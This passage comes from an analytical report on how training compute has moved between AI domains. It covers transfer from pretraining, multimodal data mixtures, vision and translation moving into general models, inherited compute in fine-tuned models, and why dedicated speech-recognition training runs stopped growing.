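Pretraining helps more when data for the task are scarce and when the pretraining data resemble the task. A tenfold larger model increases the effective data transferred (D_T) about 2.4 times, roughly the same gain as from 100 times more Python data. Models trained only on a small Python dataset stopped improving with size, while pretrained models of the same sizes kept improving. A developer who lacks data in one domain may therefore do better to wait for a larger general model than to spend years collecting data.

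For a single task, though, pretraining saves data but not compute. The pretraining text held 24 billion characters, about 170 times the Python it replaced in the example. If each run goes through its data once, a developer who pretrained a model for that task alone would use far more compute than one who could obtain 140 million characters of Python. Pretraining is worthwhile when task data can't be obtained at a reasonable price, or when many tasks share the pretrained model. General language models meet both conditions, which gives developers a reason to put compute into one shared run instead of many separate ones.

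### When pretraining hurts

Pretraining can make a model worse when data for the new task is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues found that models with 1 million parameters did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained, once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Small pretrained models still did worse with 10 or 100 times the data that would bring a model within 1% of its best performance. They call this "ossification", because the pretrained parameters seem to lose some of their ability to adapt. They didn't investigate whether better training settings would prevent it, and they say large models might behave differently.

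Fine-tuning's compute advantage also disappears as data become plentiful. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuning reached a given loss with less compute than training from scratch, not counting the compute used for pretraining. With 10 billion characters, the best results for a given amount of compute were about the same with either method.

These findings suggest that a domain should keep its own training runs if it has a lot of data unlike text. Proteins and weather fit that description, whereas robotics has little data because demonstrations are expensive to collect. But the evidence comes from a single pair of datasets, text and Python, which overlap because Python programs contain English comments and names. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models loss as a function of pretraining steps and the amount of fine-tuning data, but it also covers only transfer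 between language datasets. Neither study measured how much pretraining on text helps with data as different as protein sequences.

### Can one run learn several kinds of data?

Developers can also train one model on text, images and sound together from the start. This single run can replace several with little drawback if training on one data type improves performance on the others, but a separate run may still be worthwhile if the model has too few parameters to learn all the data types well.

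Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, found that different kinds of training data helped each other more than they competed. A model answered questions about images better when trained on 20 billion tokens of question data and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text than when trained on 100 billion tokens of question data alone. In larger runs, they added 520 billion tokens of other data to 520 billion tokens of text. With video added, the model was at least as good at predicting text similar to its training data, but slightly worse on less familiar text. Captioned images worsened text prediction more, which the researchers attributed to captions differing from ordinary writing.

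Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, found more competition. They ran 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters, and extended the Chinchilla formula from Section 4 by replacing the number of parameters and the amount of data with "effective" values:

N_eff = N·exp(c·(1 − h))

D_eff = D·exp(v·s)

Here h is the share of training tokens from the data type of interest, and s is the share from another type. A negative c means sharing the model leaves less capacity for the type of interest, and a negative v means the other data make that type's own data less useful. With three or more types, the researchers add up v·s for each of the others.

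For images, c was −0.85, and for the effect of text on images, v was −0.583. If images make up 10% of the tokens and text the rest, the model learns images as if it had 47% of its parameters and 59% of its image data. To match a model trained only on images, it would need about 2.1 times as many parameters and 1.7 times as many image tokens. Because 90% of its tokens are text, the whole run would take about 36 times as much compute.

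The largest general models have much more compute to spare than that, which weakens what looks like a strong case for separate runs. GPT-4 used 110 times as much compute as ViT-22B, the largest dedicated image-recognition model in Epoch AI's table. A company that has already paid for such a run for its text abilities can include images and still outperform the specialist model. This calculation is rough because it extrapolates coefficients from small models to large ones and assumes that image recognition uses the same kind of loss.

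Text is probably better for image recognition than the average figure suggests. Khandelwal and colleagues separated the two kinds of image task and found that text helped image understanding (v = +0.400) but hurt image generation (v = −0.716). This may be one reason general models took over recognition while companies kept training separate image and video generators.

Audio loses the most from sharing a model with text and images. At a 10% share of the tokens, it gets the equivalent of only 19% of the parameters, compared with 66% for text. Adding audio seems to do almost no harm to text or images, so a developer of a large general model loses little by including it.

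*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much extra compute a model trained on both text and images needs to match the text loss of a text-only model. The estimates were 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% for image data equal to 10%, 20% and 30% of the text tokens. The mixed models also got better at spatial reasoning problems written entirely in text. At a growth rate of 4x a year, a 16.9% increase amounts to only about six weeks of growth, so images add little to the recorded growth in language models' training compute.

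The studies disagree partly because they feed images to the model differently. Tong and colleagues passed images through SigLIP 2, an encoder that Google had already trained on billions of captioned pictures, and they usually gave text and images some separate parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues converted pictures into discrete tokens and found that all data types shared the same experts. Text and images may therefore have worked well together in Tong and colleagues' experiments partly because of the earlier run that trained SigLIP 2.

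Studies disagree about whether images and text need the same balance between model size and data in a shared model. In Tong and colleagues' standard models, the ideal amount of image data grew faster with compute than the ideal amount of text. The ratio of image data to text would rise 51-fold between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, so no single run could suit both. A mixture-of-experts design roughly halved the difference between the growth exponents. Khandelwal and colleagues, who used only mixture-of-experts models, found the same balance for images as for text.

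Whether a general model can replace separate large runs may depend largely on its size. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier work in which the benefit of combining two data types was constant, while the competition between them shrank with more parameters and data, so that past some threshold the benefit outweighed the competition. If that holds at the frontier, general models should be able to take over other domains more easily as they grow.

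### Image recognition moves into general models

Until 2020, Epoch AI observes, the largest vision and language models used similar amounts of compute. The table shows how that changed.

| Model | Released | Learned from | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B (Google) | October 2019 | Text | 3.3e22 FLOP |
| Noisy Student (Google) | November 2019 | Images | 2.6e22 FLOP |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | January 2021 | Images and captions | 1.0e22 FLOP |
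| Flamingo (DeepMind) | April 2022 | Images, video and text | 2.2e23 FLOP |
| ViT-22B (Google) | February 2023 | Images | 1.9e23 FLOP |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Images and text | 2.1e25 FLOP |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Images, sound and text | 5.0e26 FLOP |

The training compute record for models that handle both images and text rose 95-fold in the eleven months between Flamingo and GPT-4. The increase came from OpenAI training a very large language model that could also take images, not from developers devoting 95 times as much compute to vision. All of the compute used to train GPT-4 counted towards both language and vision.

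The dates don't support absorption into general models as the full explanation for vision's slowdown, because the training compute record for dedicated image recognition had been growing only 1.8x a year since 2019, well before GPT-4. CLIP may have contributed, since it learned from captions and matched a standard network on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labels. But CLIP used less compute than Noisy Student, so developers weren't yet getting image recognition as a by-product of training a giant language model. Absorption better explains why no much larger dedicated run followed ViT-22B than why growth was slow before it.

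Whether vision compute stalled depends on how much of a general run counts as vision. If 1% of Grok 4's training compute went into learning about images, that would be 5e24 FLOP, 26 times as much as ViT-22B used. Vision compute would then have grown 3.9x a year since February 2023, close to its long-run rate of around 4x. If the share was 10%, growth would have been about 10x a year. xAI and most of its competitors haven't published this share, so the measured stall applies only to separate vision runs.

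Some separate large runs continue. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter successor to DINOv2. Meta reports in *Introducing DINOv3* that the model was trained on 1.7 billion images. Epoch AI's table doesn't list it. By the 6ND formula, at 256 patches per image, its training compute would have exceeded ViT-22B's after about 10 passes over those images, so the two runs may be of similar size. Matching Grok 4's training compute would have taken more than 27,000 passes.

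DINOv3 produces a detailed description of every part of an image, which other programs use to outline objects or estimate distances. A chatbot doesn't serve this purpose well. Siméoni and colleagues also trained a version on satellite images, which rarely have captions. Developers of multimodal models often build encoders like these into their systems, so some general models still depend on a separate vision training run, though a comparatively small one.

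### Translation stopped setting records

Machine translation once had the largest training run of any kind. Google's GNMT used 6.6e21 FLOP in 2016, and Meta's NLLB, which translates between 200 languages, used 1.8e22 in July 2022, a growth rate of only 1.2x a year. The largest translation run that Epoch AI lists between them is a model from Google's GShard project, which used 4.8e22 FLOP in June 2020. Epoch AI lists no dedicated translation system after NLLB.

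General language models now do much of the translation that specialized models used to do. By the time NLLB appeared, Google had trained PaLM with about 140 times as much compute. In 2024, Google used PaLM's successor, PaLM 2, to help add 110 languages to Google Translate. PaLM 2 used 7.3e24 FLOP, about 1,100 times as much as GNMT, and all of that compute counts toward the language domain.

General models could take over translation easily because its input and output are both text and the web is full of examples. But this doesn't fully explain the pause after 2020. GPT-3 could already translate in 2020, yet Meta still thought a dedicated system was worth building in 2022, especially for languages with little text online. The later disappearance of large translation runs is more consistent with general models replacing them.

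### Fine-tuned models inherit compute

Fine-tuning also distorts the compute figures for domains that still have their own models. Epoch AI's rule is to count both the base model's pretraining and the fine-tuning (Section 1), but it seems to apply this rule unevenly in its table.

| Model | Listed compute | Language model it builds on | Compute of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 3.2e23 FLOP | GPT-3 | 3.1e23 FLOP |
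| LLaVA-OV-72B (2024) | 3.0e24 FLOP | Qwen2-72B | 3.0e24 FLOP |
| OpenVLA (2024) | 1.1e23 FLOP | Llama 2 7B | 8.4e22 FLOP |
| Flamingo (2022) | 2.2e23 FLOP | Chinchilla | 5.8e23 FLOP |

The first three totals are large enough to include the base model's training compute, which makes up almost all of two of them. Flamingo's total can't include its base model, Chinchilla, because Chinchilla alone used more compute than that. Adding Chinchilla would raise Flamingo's total to 8.0e23 FLOP and reduce the increase from Flamingo to GPT-4 from 95-fold to 26-fold.

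Epoch AI places LLaVA-OV-72B in the vision series because it answers questions about pictures, but almost all of its compute went into training Qwen2-72B on text. Treating it as the successor to ViT-22B would give a misleading growth rate of 6.4x a year for the vision record between February 2023 and August 2024.

Robotics has a similar break. Epoch AI lists Octo, a robot model trained largely from scratch, at 5.8e20 FLOP. OpenVLA came out the next month with 190 times as much. It was built on Llama 2 7B, and subtracting that model's training compute leaves 2.6e22 FLOP. OpenVLA also uses two pretrained image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which together took 1.2e22 FLOP to train. If Epoch AI counted all three models, the remaining training took about 1.4e22 FLOP. That is still 24 times as much as Octo, but nearly nine-tenths of OpenVLA's total would come from models that other teams had trained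 for other purposes.

In biology, by contrast, counting inherited compute would make growth look slower than it was. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models in its 2026 biology database are fine-tuned versions of another model. ESM-2 is the most common base, with 58 models, followed by ProtBERT with 15 and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 with 7 each. If the 58 models based on ESM-2 inherited its compute, the same 2022 training runs would be counted repeatedly, and new models would keep appearing with old totals.

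These base models are all protein models. Transfer learning has let biologists replace many separate training runs with a few larger shared ones, but this sharing has mostly been within biology.

### Where specialised models still win

Direct comparisons suggest that general language models can't yet replace models trained on biological sequences. Cai and colleagues report results for BioReason, a system that feeds a DNA model's representation of a sequence into a language model. One test asked whether a genetic variant causes disease, given its DNA sequence:

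| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 49% |
| With Nucleotide Transformer, an earlier DNA model | 61% |
| With Evo 2 | 80% |

On the sequence test, the language model alone scored no better than the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test. A separate task was to identify the disease a variant causes, given a written description of the affected gene and its biological pathway. The language model alone reached 90% on this task, and adding the DNA model made little difference. General models can draw on what scientists have written, but Evo 2 has learned patterns in DNA that no text describes. BioReason's language model has only a few billion parameters, though, so a leading general model might do better on the sequence test.

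A general model can also call a specialised one as a tool. The specialised training run is then still useful, but the general model may not rely on its output. Cai and colleagues describe an agent called Paper2Agent that used AlphaGenome, Google DeepMind's DNA model, to find which gene a cholesterol-linked variant affects. The agent named the correct gene, SORT1, and cited AlphaGenome's score as support, even though AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. It also reported that SORT1's activity fell, but experiments show that it rises.

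General models could still absorb protein modelling as they absorbed image recognition. Anthropic already appears to include protein sequences in its training data, as Section 3 noted. All the protein sequences known in early 2024, about 1.4 trillion tokens, would have added less than a tenth to Llama 3's training data, so compute is not an obstacle. It is still unclear whether learning from text improves a model's grasp of proteins, or whether the two would only share parameters and interfere with each other.

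Weather forecasting is harder for a general pretrained model to take over because the output is so unlike text. A single hourly snapshot at Pangu-Weather's resolution contains about 70 million numbers. A language model that wrote one token per number would need that many tokens for each forecast step, thousands of times more than for a long answer to a hard mathematics problem. A specialised network instead calculates the whole grid at once.

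A separate weather run is also cheap. Pangu-Weather's 4.0e22 FLOP would cost roughly $35,000 to $110,000 by the cost formula in Section 5, so a developer has little reason to accept a poorer or slower forecast from a general model. General models mainly reduce the need for specialised runs that are expensive and produce something close to text or pictures. Small runs on unusual data can continue alongside general models for a long time without ever growing large.

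### Robot control is less settled

Robotics looks more open to general models. Tong and colleagues tested how much general training data helps with robot navigation. Their models took four images from a moving robot's camera and a command, such as a distance and a turn, and predicted the next view. A planning program then used these predictions to choose a route. Training on 50 billion tokens each of navigation data and ordinary video produced better routes than training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Captioned images and plain text also helped, though less than video.

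The researchers then fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data. Performance was competitive at 1%, and larger shares barely improved it. This may not hold for tasks like folding laundry, because handling objects involves contact and grip and is harder than navigation. If it does, robot developers will need only enough demonstrations to adapt a general model, and whoever trains that model on the video will do the large training run.

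## Why did speech recognition stop growing as a separate trend?

Speech recognition has been moving into general models too. Epoch AI's table shows no new record for training compute in speech since January 2020, while general models such as GPT-4o can now process audio. But "stopped growing" could mean that researchers lost interest in speech, that developers stopped increasing the compute used to train speech-only models, or that the extra compute went into training runs that count towards other domains.

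### A trend built on nine models

The table lists nine speech-only models that either recognise speech or learn features for recognising it.

| Model | Developer | Published | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistBelief Speech | Google | December 2012 | 3.1e17 FLOP |
| ReLU-Speech | Google and two universities | May 2013 | 1.3e17 FLOP |
| TC-DNN-BLSTM-DNN | Carnegie Mellon University | April 2015 | 1.9e17 FLOP |
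| Big-Little Net (speech) | IBM | July 2018 | 4.3e17 FLOP |
| ContextNet + Noisy Student | Google | January 2020 | 8.2e21 FLOP |
| Conformer + wav2vec 2.0 + Noisy Student | Google | October 2020 | 7.6e21 FLOP |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Facebook | October 2020 | 3.9e21 FLOP |
| HuBERT | Facebook | July 2021 | 5.5e21 FLOP |
| Whisper | OpenAI | September 2022 | 4.2e21 FLOP |

From DistBelief to ContextNet, compute grew 4.2x a year, about as fast as in AI as a whole. But that rate depends almost entirely on the two end points. Compute barely changed for the first five and a half years, then rose about 19,000-fold in 18 months. A jump that large probably reflects which models are in the table more than what developers were doing. For example, the table omits Deep Speech 2, a well-known recogniser that Baidu published in 2015. Compute for speech recognition may never have followed a smooth 4x trend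 in the first place.

The evidence for a plateau is a little stronger, since five models from three companies used training compute within about a factor of two of each other. Still, they cover less than three years, and the table has no speech-only recogniser between Whisper and the table's last entry, from September 2025. A larger training run could easily be missing from the data. Peñaloza reviewed 171 papers on speech recognition from 2016 to 2023 and had to drop compute from the analysis because most of them didn't report it or give enough detail to estimate it.

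### Larger runs outside the table

At least one speech model has used far more compute than ContextNet. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of speech recognisers from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. The largest encoder, the part that turns sound into numerical features, has 6.488 billion parameters. Meta trained it on recordings without transcripts by hiding short stretches of sound and having the encoder pick the right content for each gap from 101 candidates.

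The 6ND formula from Section 1 works here if each short slice of sound, or frame, counts as a token:

1. Audio processed: 17.6 hours per batch × 1 million batches = 17.6 million hours
2. Passes over the data: 17.6 million ÷ 4.3 million hours in the dataset ≈ 4.1
3. Frames per hour: one every 20 milliseconds, or 50 per second × 3,600 seconds = 180,000
4. D = 1.76e7 hours × 180,000 ≈ 3.17e12 frames
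5. C = 6 × 6.488e9 × 3.17e12 ≈ 1.2e23 FLOP

The true figure is probably a bit higher. The formula leaves out the work of comparing frames with one another, which adds up to about 12% for 30-second clips, and the estimate doesn't include later training on transcribed speech.

Meta's encoder therefore used about 15 times as much compute as ContextNet had nearly six years earlier, which is growth of 1.6x a year. If the estimate is off by a factor of two, the rate is still between 1.4x and 1.8x, so growth slowed sharply but didn't stop. At the earlier rate of 4.2x a year, the record would have reached about 3.3e25 FLOP by then, about 270 times what Meta used.

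Similar arithmetic gives rough figures for other large speech models:

| Model | Parameters counted | Data processed | Frames per second | Estimated compute | Compared with ContextNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USM (Google, 2023) | 2 billion | 12 million hours, one pass | 25 | 1.3e22 FLOP | 1.6x |
| OWLS 18B (Carnegie Mellon and Nvidia, 2025) | 9 billion in the encoder | 1.4 million hours, with repeats and padding | 25 | 7e21 FLOP | 0.9x |
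| Audio encoder of Qwen3-Omni (Alibaba, 2025) | 0.6 billion | 20 million hours, one pass | 12.5 | 3.2e21 FLOP | 0.4x |
| Omnilingual ASR 7B (Meta, 2025) | 6.5 billion | 17.6 million hours, with repeats | 50 | 1.2e23 FLOP | 15x |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (Alibaba, 2026) | 1.7 billion | 3 trillion tokens of several kinds of data | – | 3.1e22 FLOP | 4x |

The USM estimate is the least certain. *Google USM* (Zhang, Han et al., 2023) states that a 32-layer network with 128 frames of context in each direction at every layer covers more than 327 seconds of audio, which implies 25 frames per second. The paper gives the size of the main dataset as 12 million hours, but its description of how the dataset was built mentions only about 1 million hours after filtering. Using the smaller figure would cut the compute for one pass to 1.1e21 FLOP, while further passes would raise it.

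The last row differs from the others because, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the recogniser builds on the general model Qwen3-Omni, and most of the compute in this estimate went into general multimodal training. If that row is excluded, Meta's encoder is the only model here clearly above the 2020 level.

Meta could have used much more compute for its speech model. The training run would cost $100,000 to $350,000 by the cost formula in Section 5. A year earlier, Meta had used about 310 times as much compute to train its language model Llama 3.1 405B.

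### Were there any errors left to fix?

Researchers measure recognisers by word error rate, which counts the words they get wrong (S), leave out (D) or add (I) as a share of the words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If systems had already reached the lowest possible error rate, larger runs would have been pointless. On some tests they came close.

| Test | Date | System | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
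| LibriSpeech, clean audiobook recordings | 2015 | Deep Speech 2 | 5.3% |
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobook recordings | 2021 | Best published system | 1.4% |
| Conversational speech | 2017 | Microsoft's recogniser | 5.1% |
| Open ASR Leaderboard, English average | October 2025 | Canary Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% |
| Open ASR Leaderboard, English average | December 2026 | Cohere Transcribe 2 | 4.39% |
| AA-WER index | Before September 2026 | StepAudio 2.5 ASR | 4.7% |
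| AA-WER index | September 2026 | StepAudio 3 ASR | 1.7% |

The first three figures come from a post about Whisper by Speechmatics, a company that sells transcription. Baidu's researchers measured a human error rate of 5.8% on LibriSpeech and suspected in 2015 that a general system had little room left to improve on clean read speech. Other systems then removed nearly three-quarters of the remaining errors. In 2017 Microsoft announced that its recogniser matched human transcribers on conversational speech.

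Claims of human-level accuracy can't have ended the growth in compute, because they came before the jump in 2020. But by 2021, the best systems got only one or two words in a hundred wrong on clean LibriSpeech, so improving on that test was no longer much of a reason to train a larger model.

Recognisers still make many mistakes on harder speech. One system in *NLE* (2026) got 8.3% of words wrong in meetings recorded through headsets, but 21.4% in meetings recorded through a single distant microphone. Less widely spoken languages are also hard to recognise. On the languages tested in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages* (2026), the commercial system Scribe v2 had an error rate of 6.45% and Whisper large-v3 had one of 19.34%.

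Some words also matter more than others, so an average error rate can hide the mistakes that make a voice assistant useless. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings with 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. Whisper large-v3 and Nvidia's Parakeet both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87% of the values and Parakeet 79%.

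Even on ordinary tests, error rates had more room to fall than it seemed. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that the Chinese start-up StepFun cut its error rate from 4.7% to 1.7% in one generation. The drop shows that 4.7% wasn't the lowest achievable error rate, though better data or methods, rather than more compute, could explain it.

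Near-perfect scores therefore help explain why developers lost interest in larger training runs for clean English speech around 2020, but not why so few scaled up training for speech in noisy rooms and neglected languages.

### What does a larger speech model buy?

*OWLS* (Chen, Tian et al., 2025) reports the most useful public experiments on this question. The researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, mostly on the same 180,000 hours of transcribed speech in 150 languages. They kept the other settings the same, including the number of training steps.

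Within each language, error fell roughly as a power law in model size, and the fit explained about 95% of the variation. The exponents below come from the published error rates at each pair of sizes. For Chinese, these are character error rates instead of word error rates.

| Language | Hours of training speech | Error at 0.25 billion | Error at 2 billion | Error at 18 billion | Exponent, whole range | Exponent above 2 billion |
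|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73,000 | 16.8% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 16,000 | 26.9% | 13.1% | 10.6% | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 27.5% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Italian | 700 | 37.9% | 12.2% | 9.8% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Javanese | 372 | 82.2% | 28.8% | 22.7% | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Returns to model size fell by half or more beyond 2 billion parameters, about where most developers stopped. Returns also diminished on six other English tests. The average error rate fell from 12.1% to 6.3% between 0.25 billion and 9 billion parameters, but going from 2 billion to 9 billion removed only 11% of the errors.

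Every model trained for the same number of steps, so compute rose in proportion to size and these are also rough exponents for compute. An exponent of 0.10 falls between the two that Section 4 gives for language, 0.05 for total loss and about 0.15 for reducible loss, so an unusually flat scaling curve doesn't seem to be why speech recognition stalled. The two fields differ in how much the improvement is worth. Nine times the compute saves an English speaker about two errors per hundred words, whereas a similar step in language modelling can give customers abilities they didn't have before.

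The gains were larger for the languages that recognisers handle worst. For the 50 languages with the least training data, the average error fell from 59% to 45% as the model grew from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. But these languages bring in little money, and a transcript with 45% of its words wrong is still of limited use.

The experiments probably understate what a well-tuned large model could do. The researchers used the same settings for every model to isolate the effect of size, and the 18-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 9-billion one on some tests. But Nvidia's much smaller Canary reached a word error rate of 1.5% on clean LibriSpeech, against 2.0% for the largest OWLS model. Careful choice of data and training method could evidently beat a very large increase in size, at least on an easy test.

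### Audio is plentiful, good transcripts are not

Labelled audio has an accurate transcript, which a person usually wrote for the purpose. This kind of audio is expensive, and LibriSpeech, for years the standard collection, has only 960 hours. Weakly labelled audio has a transcript of uncertain quality, such as subtitles uploaded with a video. OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of it for Whisper. Unlabelled audio has no transcript, and Zhang and colleagues call the supply "practically unlimited".

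Whisper showed the limits of weak labels. Speechmatics quotes a finding by Whisper's developers that English accuracy improved quickly up to 13,000 hours of training data and noticeably more slowly from there to 54,000. The full dataset, 12.5 times larger still, lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point. Speechmatics interprets this as a sign that the model had reached the error level of its training transcripts, and estimates that another big step would take around 10 million hours of perfectly transcribed speech. At an assumed $60 per hour of audio, that would cost $600 million, far more than training the model. Speechmatics was investing in a rival method that needs fewer transcripts, so it had an interest in this conclusion.

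The rival method of learning from unlabelled audio first does reduce the need for transcripts. Google's USM used only 3,500 hours of labelled English, compared with about 400,000 for Whisper, and made fewer errors on English YouTube videos (14.4% against 17.7%). That test favoured USM because its training data also came from YouTube, but USM also made fewer errors on recordings of African American English from outside its training data (11.2% against 13.2%).

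Developers can also let an older recogniser transcribe unlabelled audio and train the next one on the result, a method called pseudo-labelling. The "noisy student" in the name of Google's 2020 record-holder refers to a version of this. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder trained on 20 million hours, 80% of them pseudo-labelled Chinese and English speech. Alibaba's *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) both mention tens of millions of hours. Pseudo-labels can pass on the older system's mistakes, but the Qwen-Audio report describes using several recognisers to produce the labels, which may help.

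With this much audio, developers could have done larger training runs. Qwen3-ASR's encoder trained on about 40 million hours, or 1.8e12 frames at 12.5 frames per second. If each frame counts as a token, the text rule of 20 tokens per parameter from Section 3 would allow a run of 9.7e23 FLOP. At 50 frames per second, the same recordings would allow 1.6e25 FLOP. The estimate depends too much on the frame rate to set a real ceiling, but both figures are well above any speech-only run described here.

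More hours of training audio help only if they add variety. When Chen and colleagues increased the training data for a 1-billion-parameter model from 22,500 to 180,000 hours from the same sources, recognition of Korean, Polish and Dutch hardly improved. It improved a lot when they added another 180,000 hours from YouTube. For most of the world's languages, even ordinary transcripts barely exist. Keren and colleagues had to pay speakers of more than 300 languages to record new material, and collected an average of about 10 hours per language.

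Data therefore limited the quality of speech recognisers in many languages, and Whisper's results suggest that weak labels held back English recognition too. Developers could still use more compute by training on unlabelled speech, as Meta eventually did.

### Cheap, fast transcription favours small models

A recogniser for live captions has to keep up with the speaker, and a voice assistant can't start on its answer until it knows what the user said. At best, the smaller of the two Qwen3-ASR models, with 0.6 billion parameters, produces its first text after an average of 92 milliseconds. When it handles 128 recordings at once, it transcribes 2,000 seconds of speech per second.

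Faster transcription is already less accurate. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5* (2026) gives an error rate of 2.6% for Google's standard service and 4.0% for the live version, which finishes 0.4 seconds after the speaker does. If the two tests are comparable, customers who choose the live version accept about 50% more errors in return for a quick response. Part of the difference is unrelated to model size, because a live system has to output each word before it receives the rest of the sentence.

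Transcription is also very cheap. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) advertises a price of $0.10 per hour of audio. At that price, recovering the $420 million to $1.4 billion that Grok 4's final training run may have cost would take between 4 billion and 14 billion hours of audio, before any other costs.

Model size directly affects the cost of serving. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite Speech transcribed 145 hours of audio per hour on one A100 chip, while Parakeet, with 0.6 billion parameters, transcribed 3,386 hours in the same time. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour assumed in Section 5, an hour of audio costs 1 to 2 cents with Granite and less than a tenth of a cent with Parakeet. A model ten times slower than Granite would cost 10 to 21 cents, at least as much as Microsoft charges.

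Speech recognition has to be sold at low prices and respond quickly, which limits model size and keeps training compute down even when developers have huge amounts of audio. Training a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder for one pass over 40 million hours of audio at 12.5 frames per second takes 6.5e21 FLOP, less than ContextNet used in 2020. Merging slices of sound into fewer frames has also reduced compute, since a model of a given size needs a quarter as much at 12.5 frames per second as at 50.

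A developer can get around serving limits by training a large model and using it to teach a small one. Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained to imitate Whisper, was slightly more accurate than Whisper large-v3 on the leaderboard's English tests and about 40% faster. A company could therefore justify a large training run without ever serving the large model. But the run would have to improve the small model enough to recover its cost, and that is hard to argue when transcription is this cheap.

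### How language models joined in

Many newer recognisers combine an audio encoder with a language model that has already learned from text. A typical system works like this:

1. Software takes a slice of the sound every 10 milliseconds and measures its energy in 80 or 128 frequency bands.
2. A few convolutional layers merge neighbouring slices, leaving between 12.5 and 50 frames per second.
3. The encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers that reflects the sound around it.
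4. A small network, often called an adapter, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for its own tokens.
5. The language model reads the converted frames like a prompt and writes the transcript, one token at a time.

The language model helps because many words sound alike. A model of which words usually follow one another can easily distinguish "their" from "there", and it can be trained on text alone. This is the transfer described in Section 7, applied to the language half of the task.

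The older alternative, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), predicts a letter, a word piece or a blank for every frame and then merges the repeats. It is very fast because it processes all the frames at once, but it does little to ensure that the resulting sentence is plausible. Transducers, such as the one in Parakeet, are a compromise between the two approaches.

Srivastav and colleagues compared more than 60 speech recognition systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by the AI company Hugging Face. In October 2025, the four models with the lowest average error on English all combined a pretrained language model with a Conformer encoder, which adds convolution to a transformer.

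| Model | Rank | Text produced by | Average word error rate | Hours transcribed per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary Qwen 2.5B | 1 | Language model | 5.63% | 418 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 8B | 2 | Language model | 5.74% | 145 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 2B | 3 | Language model | 6.00% | 260 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 4 | Language model | 6.02% | 151 |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | 5 | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,386 |
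| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 23 | CTC | 7.40% | 2,729 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 25 | Decoder trained with the encoder | 7.44% | 146 |

Parakeet's transducer version came within half a percentage point of the winner while running eight times as fast. The models also differed in their training data and languages, so the ranking alone doesn't prove that the language model accounts for the lead.

In a closer comparison, *NLE* reports that CTC averaged 6.55% error on the leaderboard's tests, while a language model writing one token at a time averaged 5.82%, or 11% fewer errors. With the exponent of 0.10 from the OWLS experiments, that improvement would otherwise take about three times the training compute. The NLE system itself, in which a language model corrects a draft transcript all at once, did about equally well, at 5.79%, and was several times faster.

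The Iberian study compared two versions of Omnilingual ASR with the same encoder. Replacing CTC with a language-model-style decoder cut the error rate from 21.46% to 16.64%. But Keren and colleagues call that decoder "LLM-inspired", so some or all of the gain may come from its design rather than from training on text.

In March 2026, the top six in *NLE*'s comparison still included the first five models in the table above, along with Qwen3-ASR. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* that Cohere's new 2-billion-parameter model led the open models at 4.39%, behind only two commercial services. Its predecessor scored 6.26% in that comparison, but had topped the leaderboard at 5.42% in March. The tests behind the average have apparently become harder, so the improvement since 2025 is probably larger than the difference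 in raw scores. Cohere also released a version with only 450 million parameters.

General models haven't entirely replaced dedicated recognisers. In *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), a 2.3-billion-parameter recogniser had an average error rate of 5.12% on Chinese and English tests, compared with 6.24% for the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Omni. Phi-4 Multimodal, which ranked fourth on the English leaderboard in 2025, got 56% of words wrong in the Iberian study, mostly because it didn't cover some of the languages.

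Speech recognisers and general models increasingly share parts. *Whisper-AuT* (2026) notes that language models that accept audio typically rely on Whisper's encoder or a similar one, so a single training run from 2022 has served many later systems. In the other direction, Alibaba started Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR's encoder from the weights of its text model Qwen3, and counts of speech data don't include that text pretraining.

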